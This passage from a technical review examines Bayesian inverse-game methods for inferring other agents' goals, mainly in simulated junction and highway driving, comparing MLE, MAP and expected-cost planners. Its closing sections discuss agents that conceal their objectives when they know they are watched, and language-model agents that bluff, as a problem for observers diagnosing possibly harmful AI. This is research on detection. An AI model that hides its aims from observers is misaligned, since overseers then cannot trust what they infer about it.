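- The random-start MLE planner looks for the goal that best explains the observations, using gradient descent through the solver. It starts from a random point in a rectangle that covers all the plausible goals.
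- The prior-start MLE planner runs the same search from a goal drawn from the prior that the VAE learned.
- The fixed-guess planner draws one goal from that prior and never revises it.

### Collision rates

Trials are most dangerous when the other driver turns left and reaches the junction first, because the observing agent has to recognise the turn and yield. If the observing agent gets there first, it can usually pass safely whatever the other driver wants.

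Liu and colleagues count a collision whenever the cars come closer than they did in any trial with the true-goal planner, so that planner's collision rate is zero by definition. The threshold depends on the single closest approach in those trials. If that approach had been closer, the other planners' rates would have been the same or lower.

| Planner | Other car passes first | Implied collisions in 129 trials | Observing agent passes first | Implied collisions in 580 trials |
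| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | 0.0% | 0 | 0.86% | 5 |
| MAP | 0.78% | 1 | 2.24% | 13 |
| MLE, random start | 17.05% | 22 | 7.59% | 44 |
| MLE, prior start | 16.28% | 21 | 6.03% | 35 |
| Fixed guess | 17.83% | 23 | 7.59% | 44 |

The counts are reconstructed from the published percentages. Neither paper states how many trials fell into each group, and 129 and 580 are the smallest numbers that reproduce all the percentages. They add up to 709, reasonably close to the 750 left turns expected from 1,500 trials at even odds. With twice as many trials in the first group, the total would be 838, which is very unlikely, so the counts are probably right.

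On these counts, the difference between 0.0% and 0.78% is a single collision. A planner with a true collision rate of 2.3% would still have a 5% chance of completing 129 trials without one. The difference between 1 collision and 22 is much stronger evidence. If the MAP and random-start MLE planners were equally safe, a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 repetitions.

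On the junction trials alone, the advantage of expected-cost planning over MAP planning is less certain. Across both groups, the expected-cost planner had 5 collisions and the MAP planner had 14. If the planners were equally safe and all the runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The result is consistent with the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that planning for expected cost keeps cars further apart.

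Liu and colleagues write that in the easier group, every planner except the fixed guess was about as safe as the true-goal planner. This overstates the safety of the random-start MLE planner, which had the same collision rate as the fixed guess.

### Why the MLE planners fail

Before the other car reaches the junction, its behaviour is uninformative about its goal. Liu and colleagues showed this by computing the likelihood of goals all over the junction at two moments in one encounter. A large region of goals explained the other car's movements almost equally well, so the MLE search could end almost anywhere in that region.

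In this encounter, the search kept placing the goal in front of the other car. The observing agent concluded that the car would go straight, and drove into the junction fast. When the other car turned left, the estimate moved towards the correct goal, but too late for the observing agent to avoid a collision.

The expected-cost planner began the same scenario with a posterior that gave the two directions roughly equal probability. It planned cautiously and yielded. As the other car approached, the posterior shifted towards a left turn until only one peak remained.

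A better optimiser would not solve this problem. If the likelihood is almost flat, finding its exact maximum mostly means fitting the measurement noise.

### Most of the gain comes from the prior

Neither the learned prior nor the observations helped much alone. In the dangerous trials, the fixed-guess planner, which used only the prior, collided 17.83% of the time, and the random-start MLE planner, which used only the observations, collided 17.05% of the time. The MAP planner used both and collided 0.78% of the time.

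Most of the improvement came from switching from one point estimate (MLE) to another (MAP), rather than from planning with a whole distribution. By the implied counts, replacing the random-start MLE planner with the MAP planner removed 21 of the 22 collisions in the dangerous trials and 31 of the 44 in the easier ones. Switching from MAP to expected-cost planning removed one more in the dangerous trials and eight more in the easier ones.

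Starting the MLE search from the learned prior helped much less, removing one of the 22 collisions in the dangerous trials and nine of the 44 in the easier ones. Where the likelihood is flat, the search stays at its starting point, so the planner acts as if it had a fixed guess. Where the likelihood slopes slightly, the search follows the slope, even away from every plausible destination. In a true MAP search, the prior would keep pulling the estimate back.

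The MAP planner's low collision rate is harder to explain. When the posterior is split evenly between a left turn and going straight, its peak may fall on either, so the planner should sometimes wrongly assume that the other driver will go straight. The low rate suggests that the posterior usually shifted towards a left turn while there was still time to yield.

An invented example shows how the prior could make weak evidence sufficient. Suppose the other car slows slightly on its approach. This is twice as probable if the driver wants to turn left as if they want to go straight, and four times as probable if their goal is only a few metres ahead. An agent using the MLE infers the nearby goal, expects the car to stop before the junction, and drives on. But hardly any driver in the training data has such a goal, so the posterior probability of a left turn is about 67%, and the MAP planner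 yields.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the prior, because the MAP and MLE planners also compute their estimates differently. The MAP planner uses a network trained on the whole dataset, while the MLE planners run a local search at every step. Some of the MLE planners' collisions may come from searches that stopped at poor estimates.

A fairer test would add a planner that searches over the VAE's hidden variable z for the maximum of

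ln p(y | z) + ln p(z).

It would use gradient descent through the solver, as the MLE planners do, but would add the learned prior. If it did about as well as the MAP planner, the prior would account for nearly all of the gain.

The papers also claim that the VAE infers objectives more accurately than MLE methods. The evidence from the 1,500 junction trials is indirect, because they measure how close the cars came to each other and the observing agent's cost, but not the distance between the inferred and true goals.

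### What caution costs

When the other driver goes straight, the cars do not interfere with each other, and the best plan is to drive on. The MAP planner was the most efficient in these trials. The expected-cost planner was slightly more cautious in a few of them, which raised its cost. The fixed-guess planner did worst, as expected, because it often keeps planning for a left turn after the other car has clearly gone straight.

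When the other driver turned left and passed first, the expected-cost planner again had a slightly higher cost than the MAP planner, but both had much lower costs than the other planners that did not know the goal.

However, planning for a single objective also caused delays. In some trials where the observing agent was due to pass first, the two cars arrived at almost the same time. With the MAP planner, both accelerated into the junction and then had to brake. Liu and colleagues saw no such failures with the expected-cost planner, which also had lower costs in this group. It was therefore safer and more efficient in these trials, and its caution was a disadvantage mainly when the other driver went straight.

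The overall balance depends on how often each situation occurs. Half of the simulated drivers wanted to turn left. At a junction where one driver in 50 does, the observing agent would meet far more drivers going straight, so small delays would matter more in the average cost. A correct posterior would also start from a much lower probability of a left turn, so the planner would have less reason to be cautious.

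### A free road and a blocked one

The highway experiment tests inference without planning. The observing agent has to infer a rear driver's preferred speed from 15 time steps of both cars' speeds. The rear driver again belongs to either the slow or the fast group.

When the front car was faster than the rear driver wanted to go, the posterior had a single narrow peak at the correct speed. When the front car held up the rear driver, the posterior was broad, with two peaks, and close to the prior.

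Liu and colleagues show these results for selected trials. A broad posterior is not always right for a blocked driver. In the earlier example, a posterior with two large peaks would be wrong for the driver held up at 10 metres per second. A stricter test would compare the network's posterior with the exact one over the whole range of front-car speeds, which would be easy with only one unknown number.

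### Three unknown drivers

In Liu and colleagues' demonstration with three other drivers, the VAE had to infer six coordinates instead of two. The posterior for each driver's goal started broad, with several peaks, and narrowed to the true goal as the cars moved. The demonstration did not include a planner, so there are no collision rates to compare with those from the two-car trials.

Planning would probably be much slower than inference, which ran about 150 times per second. If each of the three drivers may go one of two ways, a contingency game has eight combinations, and two clusters of samples cannot represent them all. With 16 combinations, the solver by Lechardoy and colleagues typically took over 300 times as long as one inference step in this experiment.

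### Adding a camera image

For the experiments with images, Jain and colleagues moved the junction to CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic graphics. Low-level controllers steered the cars along their planned paths, so the cars no longer followed them exactly. Jain and colleagues compared two versions of the VAE. One used only trajectories, and the other also used an image of the car from above. Both used the expected-cost planner, and each had 500 runs per experiment.

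In the first experiment, the other car's colour revealed its direction. Blue cars turned left and red cars went straight, and the two were equally likely. When the other driver turned left and passed first, the collision rate was 0.0% with the image and 1.57% without it. When the observing agent passed first, there were no collisions with or without the image.

One run without the image shows that even a good posterior may not be enough. The posterior correctly included both directions at first, but by the time it had concentrated on a left turn, the planner had already committed to passing on the right. The cars came too close, the planner could find no permissible plan, and the observing agent had to brake hard. With the image, the observing agent expected the left turn from the start and yielded smoothly.

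The second experiment used the weaker clue from the earlier example, in which trucks cannot turn left but cars may go either way. Colour was now random. In trials where a car turned left, the collision rate was 0.58% with the image and 1.73% without it. Jain and colleagues had expected the two versions to behave similarly in these trials, because seeing that the vehicle is a car reveals little about its direction.

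These differences in safety probably reflect only a few runs. The smallest collision counts consistent with the reported figures are 0 against 2 in 127 trials for the first experiment and 1 against 3 in 173 for the second. Combined, that is 1 against 5, and two equally safe versions would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The experiments therefore do not establish that images reduce collisions, although it would be surprising if a reliable turn signal did not help.

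The results for steering are more convincing because they do not depend on rare events. Without the image, the observing agent tended to steer away from an oncoming car or truck until the vehicle's direction became clear. With the image, it steered much less when a red car was going straight, and somewhat less when a blue car was turning left and passing first. It also steered less for trucks and passed closer to them, which was reasonable because the trucks could not turn into its path. The two versions had similar overall costs because the cost function gives steering little weight compared with distance to the goal and closeness to the other car.

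The experiments are also a small check on the original result. The expected-cost planner without images collided in 0.0% of the dangerous trials in 2024 and 1.57% in CARLA, with the same distance threshold. The difference could be due to chance or to the less exact control of the cars, but the method clearly does not always prevent collisions.

### Limits of the comparison

The learned prior produced most of the gain, and the simulation guaranteed that this prior was suitable because the training and test drivers had goals from the same distribution, with equal numbers turning left and going straight. If only 2% of the training drivers had turned left, evidence twice as probable for a left turn as for going straight would raise the probability of a left turn to only about 4%, and the MAP planner would drive on. The evidence would have to be 49 times as probable for a left turn to make the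 two directions equally likely. An MLE does not depend on the prior, so the VAE's advantage might shrink or reverse.

The simulated drivers also play exactly the game the solver assumes, with cost functions of the assumed form and full knowledge of the observing agent's goal. Real drivers may be wrong about one another's goals, and *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) finds that ordinary inverse games cannot capture the resulting behaviour.

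Neither paper's experiments involved human drivers or physical robots. The point-estimate approach has a slight advantage here because its planner has also run on a real robot, as Peters notes in *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026).

Neither paper tests a particle filter or an unscented Kalman filter against the VAE in the driving trials, so the results support using a prior but do not show that a VAE is the best way to use one. A much simpler method might work well at this junction. An engineer could specify the two destinations by hand and track a probability for each, which would require solving two games per step. The VAE should have a greater advantage when nobody knows the likely objectives in advance.

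The inferred objectives were also simple, consisting of two coordinates at the two-car junction and one preferred speed on the highway. *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (2025) criticises Bayesian work on inverse games for being restricted to low-dimensional parameters, such as a navigation goal. Inferring weights on safety or comfort would be a harder test.

Much of the evidence comes from overlapping teams. Xinjie Liu and Lasse Peters co-wrote both junction papers and co-developed the MLE method used as the baseline, and Peters also led the work on the contingency planner. They are well placed to implement the baseline properly, but another group might choose different competing methods and harder conditions. Liu and colleagues published their code in September 2024, so others can repeat the experiments, but no independent group appears to have published a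 replication. A simple and useful variation would be to change the proportion of left turns between training and testing.

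## When the other agents do not play the assumed game

In the junction trials, the simulated drivers solved the same kind of game that the observing agent used to infer their goals. Real people may misjudge one another, look only a few seconds ahead or care about things that the game leaves out. The posterior does not show this mismatch, because Bayes' rule only compares the values of θ that the model allows. With more data, the posterior usually narrows around whichever value fits best, even if none fits well.

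### What the players believe about one another

In an ordinary inverse game, the observer doesn't know the players' objectives, but the players know each other's. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this assumption reasonable for people who know each other, and note that players without this knowledge would change their behaviour as they learned more. The assumption is harder to justify for drivers who meet at a crossing, since they are usually strangers.

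In the earlier crossing game, an observer can infer the wrong preferences by assuming that the drivers know each other's. A driver who prefers speed θ and believes the other prefers φ will drive at (4θ − 2φ)/3. If both drivers prefer 15 metres per second and know this about each other, both drive at 10. If each instead wrongly believes the other prefers 18, both drive at 8. An observer who assumes shared knowledge will find that preferences of 12 fit these speeds exactly, and will expect both drivers to drive at 12 on an empty road, where they would actually drive at 15.

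*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, by Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, treats such beliefs as further unknowns. With two agents, the unknowns are

Θ₁ = (θ₁₁, θ₁₂) and Θ₂ = (θ₂₁, θ₂₂),

where θ₁₁ is what agent 1 wants and θ₁₂ is what agent 1 believes agent 2 wants. Each agent solves the game as if its beliefs were correct. This gives it a plan for both agents, but it carries out only its own part, û₁(Θ₁) or û₂(Θ₂). The observer searches for the objectives and beliefs that minimise

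L = ‖y₁ − û₁(Θ₁)‖² + ‖y₂ − û₂(Θ₂)‖²,

where y₁ and y₂ are the agents' observed actions. An ordinary, or level-1, inverse game is the special case in which Θ₁ and Θ₂ are equal. With N agents, a level-2 game has N² objectives to infer instead of N.

The search uses gradient descent through a differentiable equilibrium solver, as in the level-1 case, but it can stop at a local optimum. Khan and colleagues prove that L is not convex even when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. In their example, two candidate answers have losses of 0.061 and 0.603. If L were convex, the loss at the midpoint between the two answers would be at most 0.332, but it is 0.404.

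In a test of the method, two simulated cars travelled side by side on a two-lane road. Both had the same target lane, which one of them already occupied. Across 64 simulations, the cars' beliefs about each other's goals varied. When these beliefs were correct, the car in the other lane changed lanes successfully. When they were moderately wrong, it could still change lanes, though sometimes aggressively. Larger errors often left the cars deadlocked.

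They then applied both kinds of inference to a case where the cars were initially deadlocked but later resolved it. The centre of the desired lane was 1 metre from the edge of the road. Both methods first estimated that the cars were aiming for the middle of the road, at 2 metres, but eventually found the correct lane. The level-2 method, which also estimated the cars' beliefs, at first attributed the deadlock to each car believing that the other wanted the middle of the road, which was wrong. The search had started every estimate at 2 metres, so this explanation may reflect the starting point more than the data.

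When the second car began to change lanes, the estimate of its belief about the first car quickly became accurate. The estimate of the first car's belief never became fully accurate, because that belief stopped affecting how the first car drove once the cars were apart. However, the estimate was still right about which lane the first car believed the second one wanted.

Level-2 inference also makes the data more ambiguous. At the crossing, a speed of 8 fits every combination of θ and φ for which 4θ − 2φ = 24. The driver may prefer 15 and believe the other prefers 18, or prefer 10 and believe the other prefers 8. Watching the same encounter for longer would not show which combination is right, but seeing the driver alone on the road would. A posterior could represent all these combinations, but Khan and colleagues compute a point estimate and describe reasoning about competing explanations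 as an open challenge.

When the observing agent is also a player, the others have beliefs about it too. *Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games* (2022) models a game in which the other agents know the true situation and wrongly believe that the observing agent also knows it. A driver with this belief might turn left across the observing agent's path, expecting it to yield, before that agent has had a chance to recognise the turn.

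### Noisy and short-sighted players

*Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (2021) questions whether human demonstrators reach a Nash equilibrium, since that requires perfect rationality and equilibria are generally intractable to compute. It uses a looser form of equilibrium that, like quantal response equilibrium, allows for players of bounded rationality.

Ignoring this noise makes the posterior too narrow. Suppose a sensor measures an unobstructed driver's speed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, but the speed varies around the driver's preference with a standard deviation of 0.5. An observer who allows only for sensor error will report a 90% interval of about ±0.16 around a single reading. That interval will contain the preferred speed only about a quarter of the time. Assuming more noise fixes this, but only if the observer knows roughly how inconsistent drivers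 are.

Short-sightedness is harder to deal with because it shifts behaviour in a consistent direction. Armstrong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*, give each agent its own discount factor γ and write its total cost as

Jᵢ = Σ γᵢᵗ Cᵢ(t),

where Cᵢ(t) is the agent's cost at time step t. Most inverse games implicitly set γ to 1, so that all moments count equally. With γ = 0.7 and ten steps per second, a cost that lies one second ahead counts for only about 3% of what it would count for now. A driver like this brakes late. An observer who assumes γ = 1 may conclude that the driver hardly minds near misses, when the driver minds them a great deal but only once they are imminent.

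Armstrong and colleagues infer γ together with the other unknown parameters, again by differentiating an equilibrium solver. They report that this reduced the error in the trajectories by over 33% on average, compared with the same method with γ fixed at 1. They tested it on two simulated short-sighted delivery robots crossing each other's paths, and on a drone recording of two pedestrians and two cars at a junction in Aachen.

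The recording makes this one of the few tests on human behaviour, but it covers a single encounter of about six and a half seconds. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the inference many times with different artificial noise, which tests robustness to noise but does not measure how often people are short-sighted. Some of the improvement may come simply from having one more adjustable number per agent. Even without added noise, both methods had some error, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to the open-loop strategies and the limited form of the cost functions.

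The discount factor can be hard to identify. In the symmetrical robot crossing, the equilibrium was nearly the same whenever the two robots had similar discount factors above about 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulled the estimates towards 1, which works like a weak prior in favour of farsighted agents. In a separate driving simulation, a robot that inferred foresight while turning left stayed more than 6 metres from every other car in all 50 runs. That test had no competing planner, so it does not show whether inferring foresight made the robot safer.

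### One objective, several equilibria

Perfectly rational players who know one another's objectives may still have more than one equilibrium to choose from. In their 2020 work on strategy alignment, Peters and colleagues found two equilibria when two simulated players crossed paths, one for each player going first. With three players they found eight, made up of the six possible orders of crossing and two in which everyone moved around the centre in a circle, either clockwise or anticlockwise.

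A solver returns one equilibrium for each θ, so if the agents play a different equilibrium, the observer may mistake this for a different objective. Suppose a driver is equally likely to be hurried or relaxed, and the solver predicts that a hurried driver goes first while a relaxed one waits. If the observer allows a 1% chance that each prediction is wrong and then sees the driver wait, its probability that the driver is hurried falls to 1%. But drivers also settle the order by eye contact or local custom. If, as a result, hurried drivers wait in 30% of such encounters and relaxed ones in 60%, the correct probability is 33%.

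The likelihood should therefore cover every equilibrium k that the players might choose:

p(y | θ) = Σ p(k | θ) p(y | θ, k).

This requires finding the equilibria and knowing how often players choose each. *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (2020) discards equilibria that are worse for everyone than some other equilibrium. That would not help in the two-player crossing, where each player does slightly better by going first. Peters and colleagues also warn that people may not find the best equilibrium even when one exists.

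The particle filter used 50 random starting strategies, or particles, for three players and 150 for five. It merges particles that reach the same equilibrium, but it cannot infer an equilibrium that none of the starting strategies leads to. When the players' objectives were known, updating one solution took just under 2 milliseconds with three players, and updating all 150 took 19.7 seconds with five players on a single processor thread. Merging and eliminating particles reduced the five-player average to 3.2 seconds.

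The filter also assumes that the people have already agreed on an equilibrium. When two pedestrians both step to the same side, then both step back, no single equilibrium explains what they are doing.

### An objective with something missing

An observer can only infer wants that θ is able to express. In the earlier game on a line, player 1 wants to be near zero and near player 2, and player 2 wants to be near player 1 and near its target, θ. Suppose player 2's target is 1.2, but it also likes to be near a shop at zero, with a cost of

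J₂ = (y − 1.2)² + (y − x)² + y².

The players settle at x = 0.24 and y = 0.48. If the observer's model has no shop, a target of 0.72 reproduces both positions exactly. More observations of the same encounter will narrow the posterior around 0.72, and no test of fit will reveal the mistake. It shows only when something changes, for example if player 1 leaves. The observer then expects player 2 to move to 0.72, but player 2 moves to 0.6.

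Villin and Dimitrakakis's model includes an altruism weight, which other models lack, but the weight has to be the same towards everyone. If a chef is kind to one colleague and hostile to another, an observer who compares the two pairs may wrongly attribute the difference to what the chef wants from the kitchen. Observing several groups, which made the objectives identifiable under the original assumption, could then mislead the observer.

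Each feature an observer adds removes one possible source of bias but also adds one more parameter to estimate from the same behaviour, so including every conceivable feature is not a solution either.

### An agent the prior did not expect

A prior can be wrong without ruling out the true objective. Suppose the observing agent gives the driver's true objective a prior probability of 0.01 and a single alternative 0.99, and that every observation is twice as probable under the true objective. The odds in favour of the true objective then start at 1 to 99 and double with each observation.

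| Observations | Probability of the true objective, prior 0.5 | Probability of the true objective, prior 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 89% | 7% |
| 5 | 97% | 24% |
| 7 | 99% | 56% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The agent passes 95% after five observations if it starts from even odds, and after 11 if it starts from the poor prior. The poor prior delays recognition by ln 99 / ln r observations, where r is how many times more probable each observation is under the true objective. For r = 2, the delay is between six and seven observations, or about two-thirds of a second at ten observations per second. For less informative behaviour, with r = 1.1, it is 48 observations, or nearly five seconds. A car travelling at 14 metres per second covers about 67 metres in that time.

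If the true objective has a prior probability of zero, the agent never recognises it and may become certain of a false one. Suppose the agent considers only a left turn and going straight, but the driver is pulling into a petrol station between the two routes. The car is 3 metres from the position predicted for a left turn and 4 metres from the position predicted for going straight. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres around each prediction, the car's position is over a million times more likely under the left-turn hypothesis, so the posterior gives that hypothesis almost all the probability. Yet the car is six standard deviations from where that hypothesis predicts, which would hardly ever happen if the driver were turning left.

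One remedy is to add a hypothesis for "something else", with a prior probability of 1%, under which the car is equally likely to be anywhere along a 20-metre stretch. Its posterior probability is then more than 99.99% in the petrol-station case, but only about 1% if the driver is really turning left and the car is 1 metre from the predicted position. When this hypothesis is probable, a planner should keep its distance because it can't predict where the car will go.

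Peters and colleagues describe earlier robot planners that also infer how accurate their model of a person is and make less confident predictions when that person behaves unexpectedly. Those planners treat each person as acting independently, so they do not solve a game. Liu's test with unusually fast drivers showed that the VAE has no comparable safeguard.

### Agents that know they are watched

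All these errors can happen by accident, but a player who benefits from being misread may cause one on purpose. For example, a driver could drift left to make a cautious self-driving car give way, then go straight.

Suppose that some poachers in the wildlife reserve of Bergerault and colleagues hide their preferences while the rangers are studying them. Half of all poachers prefer the north of the reserve and half prefer the south, and an honest poacher goes to the preferred area on 90% of days. If the rangers see a poacher go south five days in a row and assume the poacher is honest, they will calculate a probability of about 0.002% that the poacher prefers the north.

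To allow for concealment, the rangers need a different likelihood:

p(y | θ) = (1 − c) p(y | θ, honest) + c p(y | θ, concealing),

where c is the proportion of poachers with objective θ who conceal it. Let c be 20% for those who prefer the north, and suppose that they always go south while the rangers are watching. After five days in the south, the probability that the poacher prefers the north is now 25%. After 20 days it rises to 62%, because a poacher who honestly preferred the south would probably have gone north at least once by then.

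A more careful poacher would go north on 10% of days, as an honest southerner does. The rangers then cannot distinguish the two, and the probability that someone who behaves like a southerner prefers the north stays at about 17% however long they watch. The objective cannot be identified from behaviour alone, and the answer depends entirely on the assumed value of c.

A longer study may help by making concealment less worthwhile. If the poacher loses 10 for each day in the south and gains 100 by misleading the rangers, concealment is worthwhile for at most ten days. Observations that the poacher does not know about would also help. In a full model, c would not be fixed, because the poacher's reason to conceal depends on how the rangers will use what they learn. The solver would then need to compute an equilibrium in which players choose actions partly for their effect on the observer's posterior.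 The level-2 model does not do this, because its agents have beliefs about one another but do not try to influence one another's beliefs.

### Software agents and language models

Inverse games have uses beyond road traffic. Goktas and colleagues fitted a game to data from Spanish electricity markets and predicted prices better than ARIMA, a standard time-series forecasting method. They looked for payoffs and an equilibrium that together reproduce the observations on average. But they note that several equilibria can produce the same history of play, so accurate price forecasts do not show that the inferred payoffs are right.

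Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest using inferred altruism to help diagnose AI agents whose aims may be harmful. A software agent that has learned its behaviour by playing with certain partners may respond badly to new ones, in which case it is not at an equilibrium with them. An objective inferred from its old games could then fail to predict its behaviour with the new partners. But its developers can run identical copies of it with any partners they choose, and so get the variety that identification often requires. An observer of human drivers can rarely arrange this.

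The existing evidence applies even less directly to language-model agents. Liu and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their posteriors on simulated players, none of which was a language model. An agent that negotiates in words has no short list of actions to put into an equilibrium solver, and its aims may change with its instructions. It may also bluff, which is normal in a negotiation but misleads an observer who assumes honest play.

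An observer who can run the same model as the other agent could estimate the likelihood without computing an equilibrium. Suppose a language-model buyer refuses a price of 90, and its limit is either 80 or 100. The observer gives copies of the model each limit, replays the conversation up to that point and counts the refusals. Suppose 95 of 100 copies refuse with a limit of 80, and 30 of 100 refuse with a limit of 100 to hold out for a better price. An observer who began with even odds would then assign a 76% probability to the limit of 80. This method accounts for ordinary bluffing, but it would go wrong if the real buyer's instructions about how to negotiate differed from those given to the copies.

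Calibration would be easier to test here than with human drivers, because the researchers would assign the limits themselves. They could draw a limit at random for each of several hundred negotiations and compare it with the posterior computed from the transcript. They could then repeat the test with buyers told to hide their limits, to measure how well calibrated the posteriors remain.
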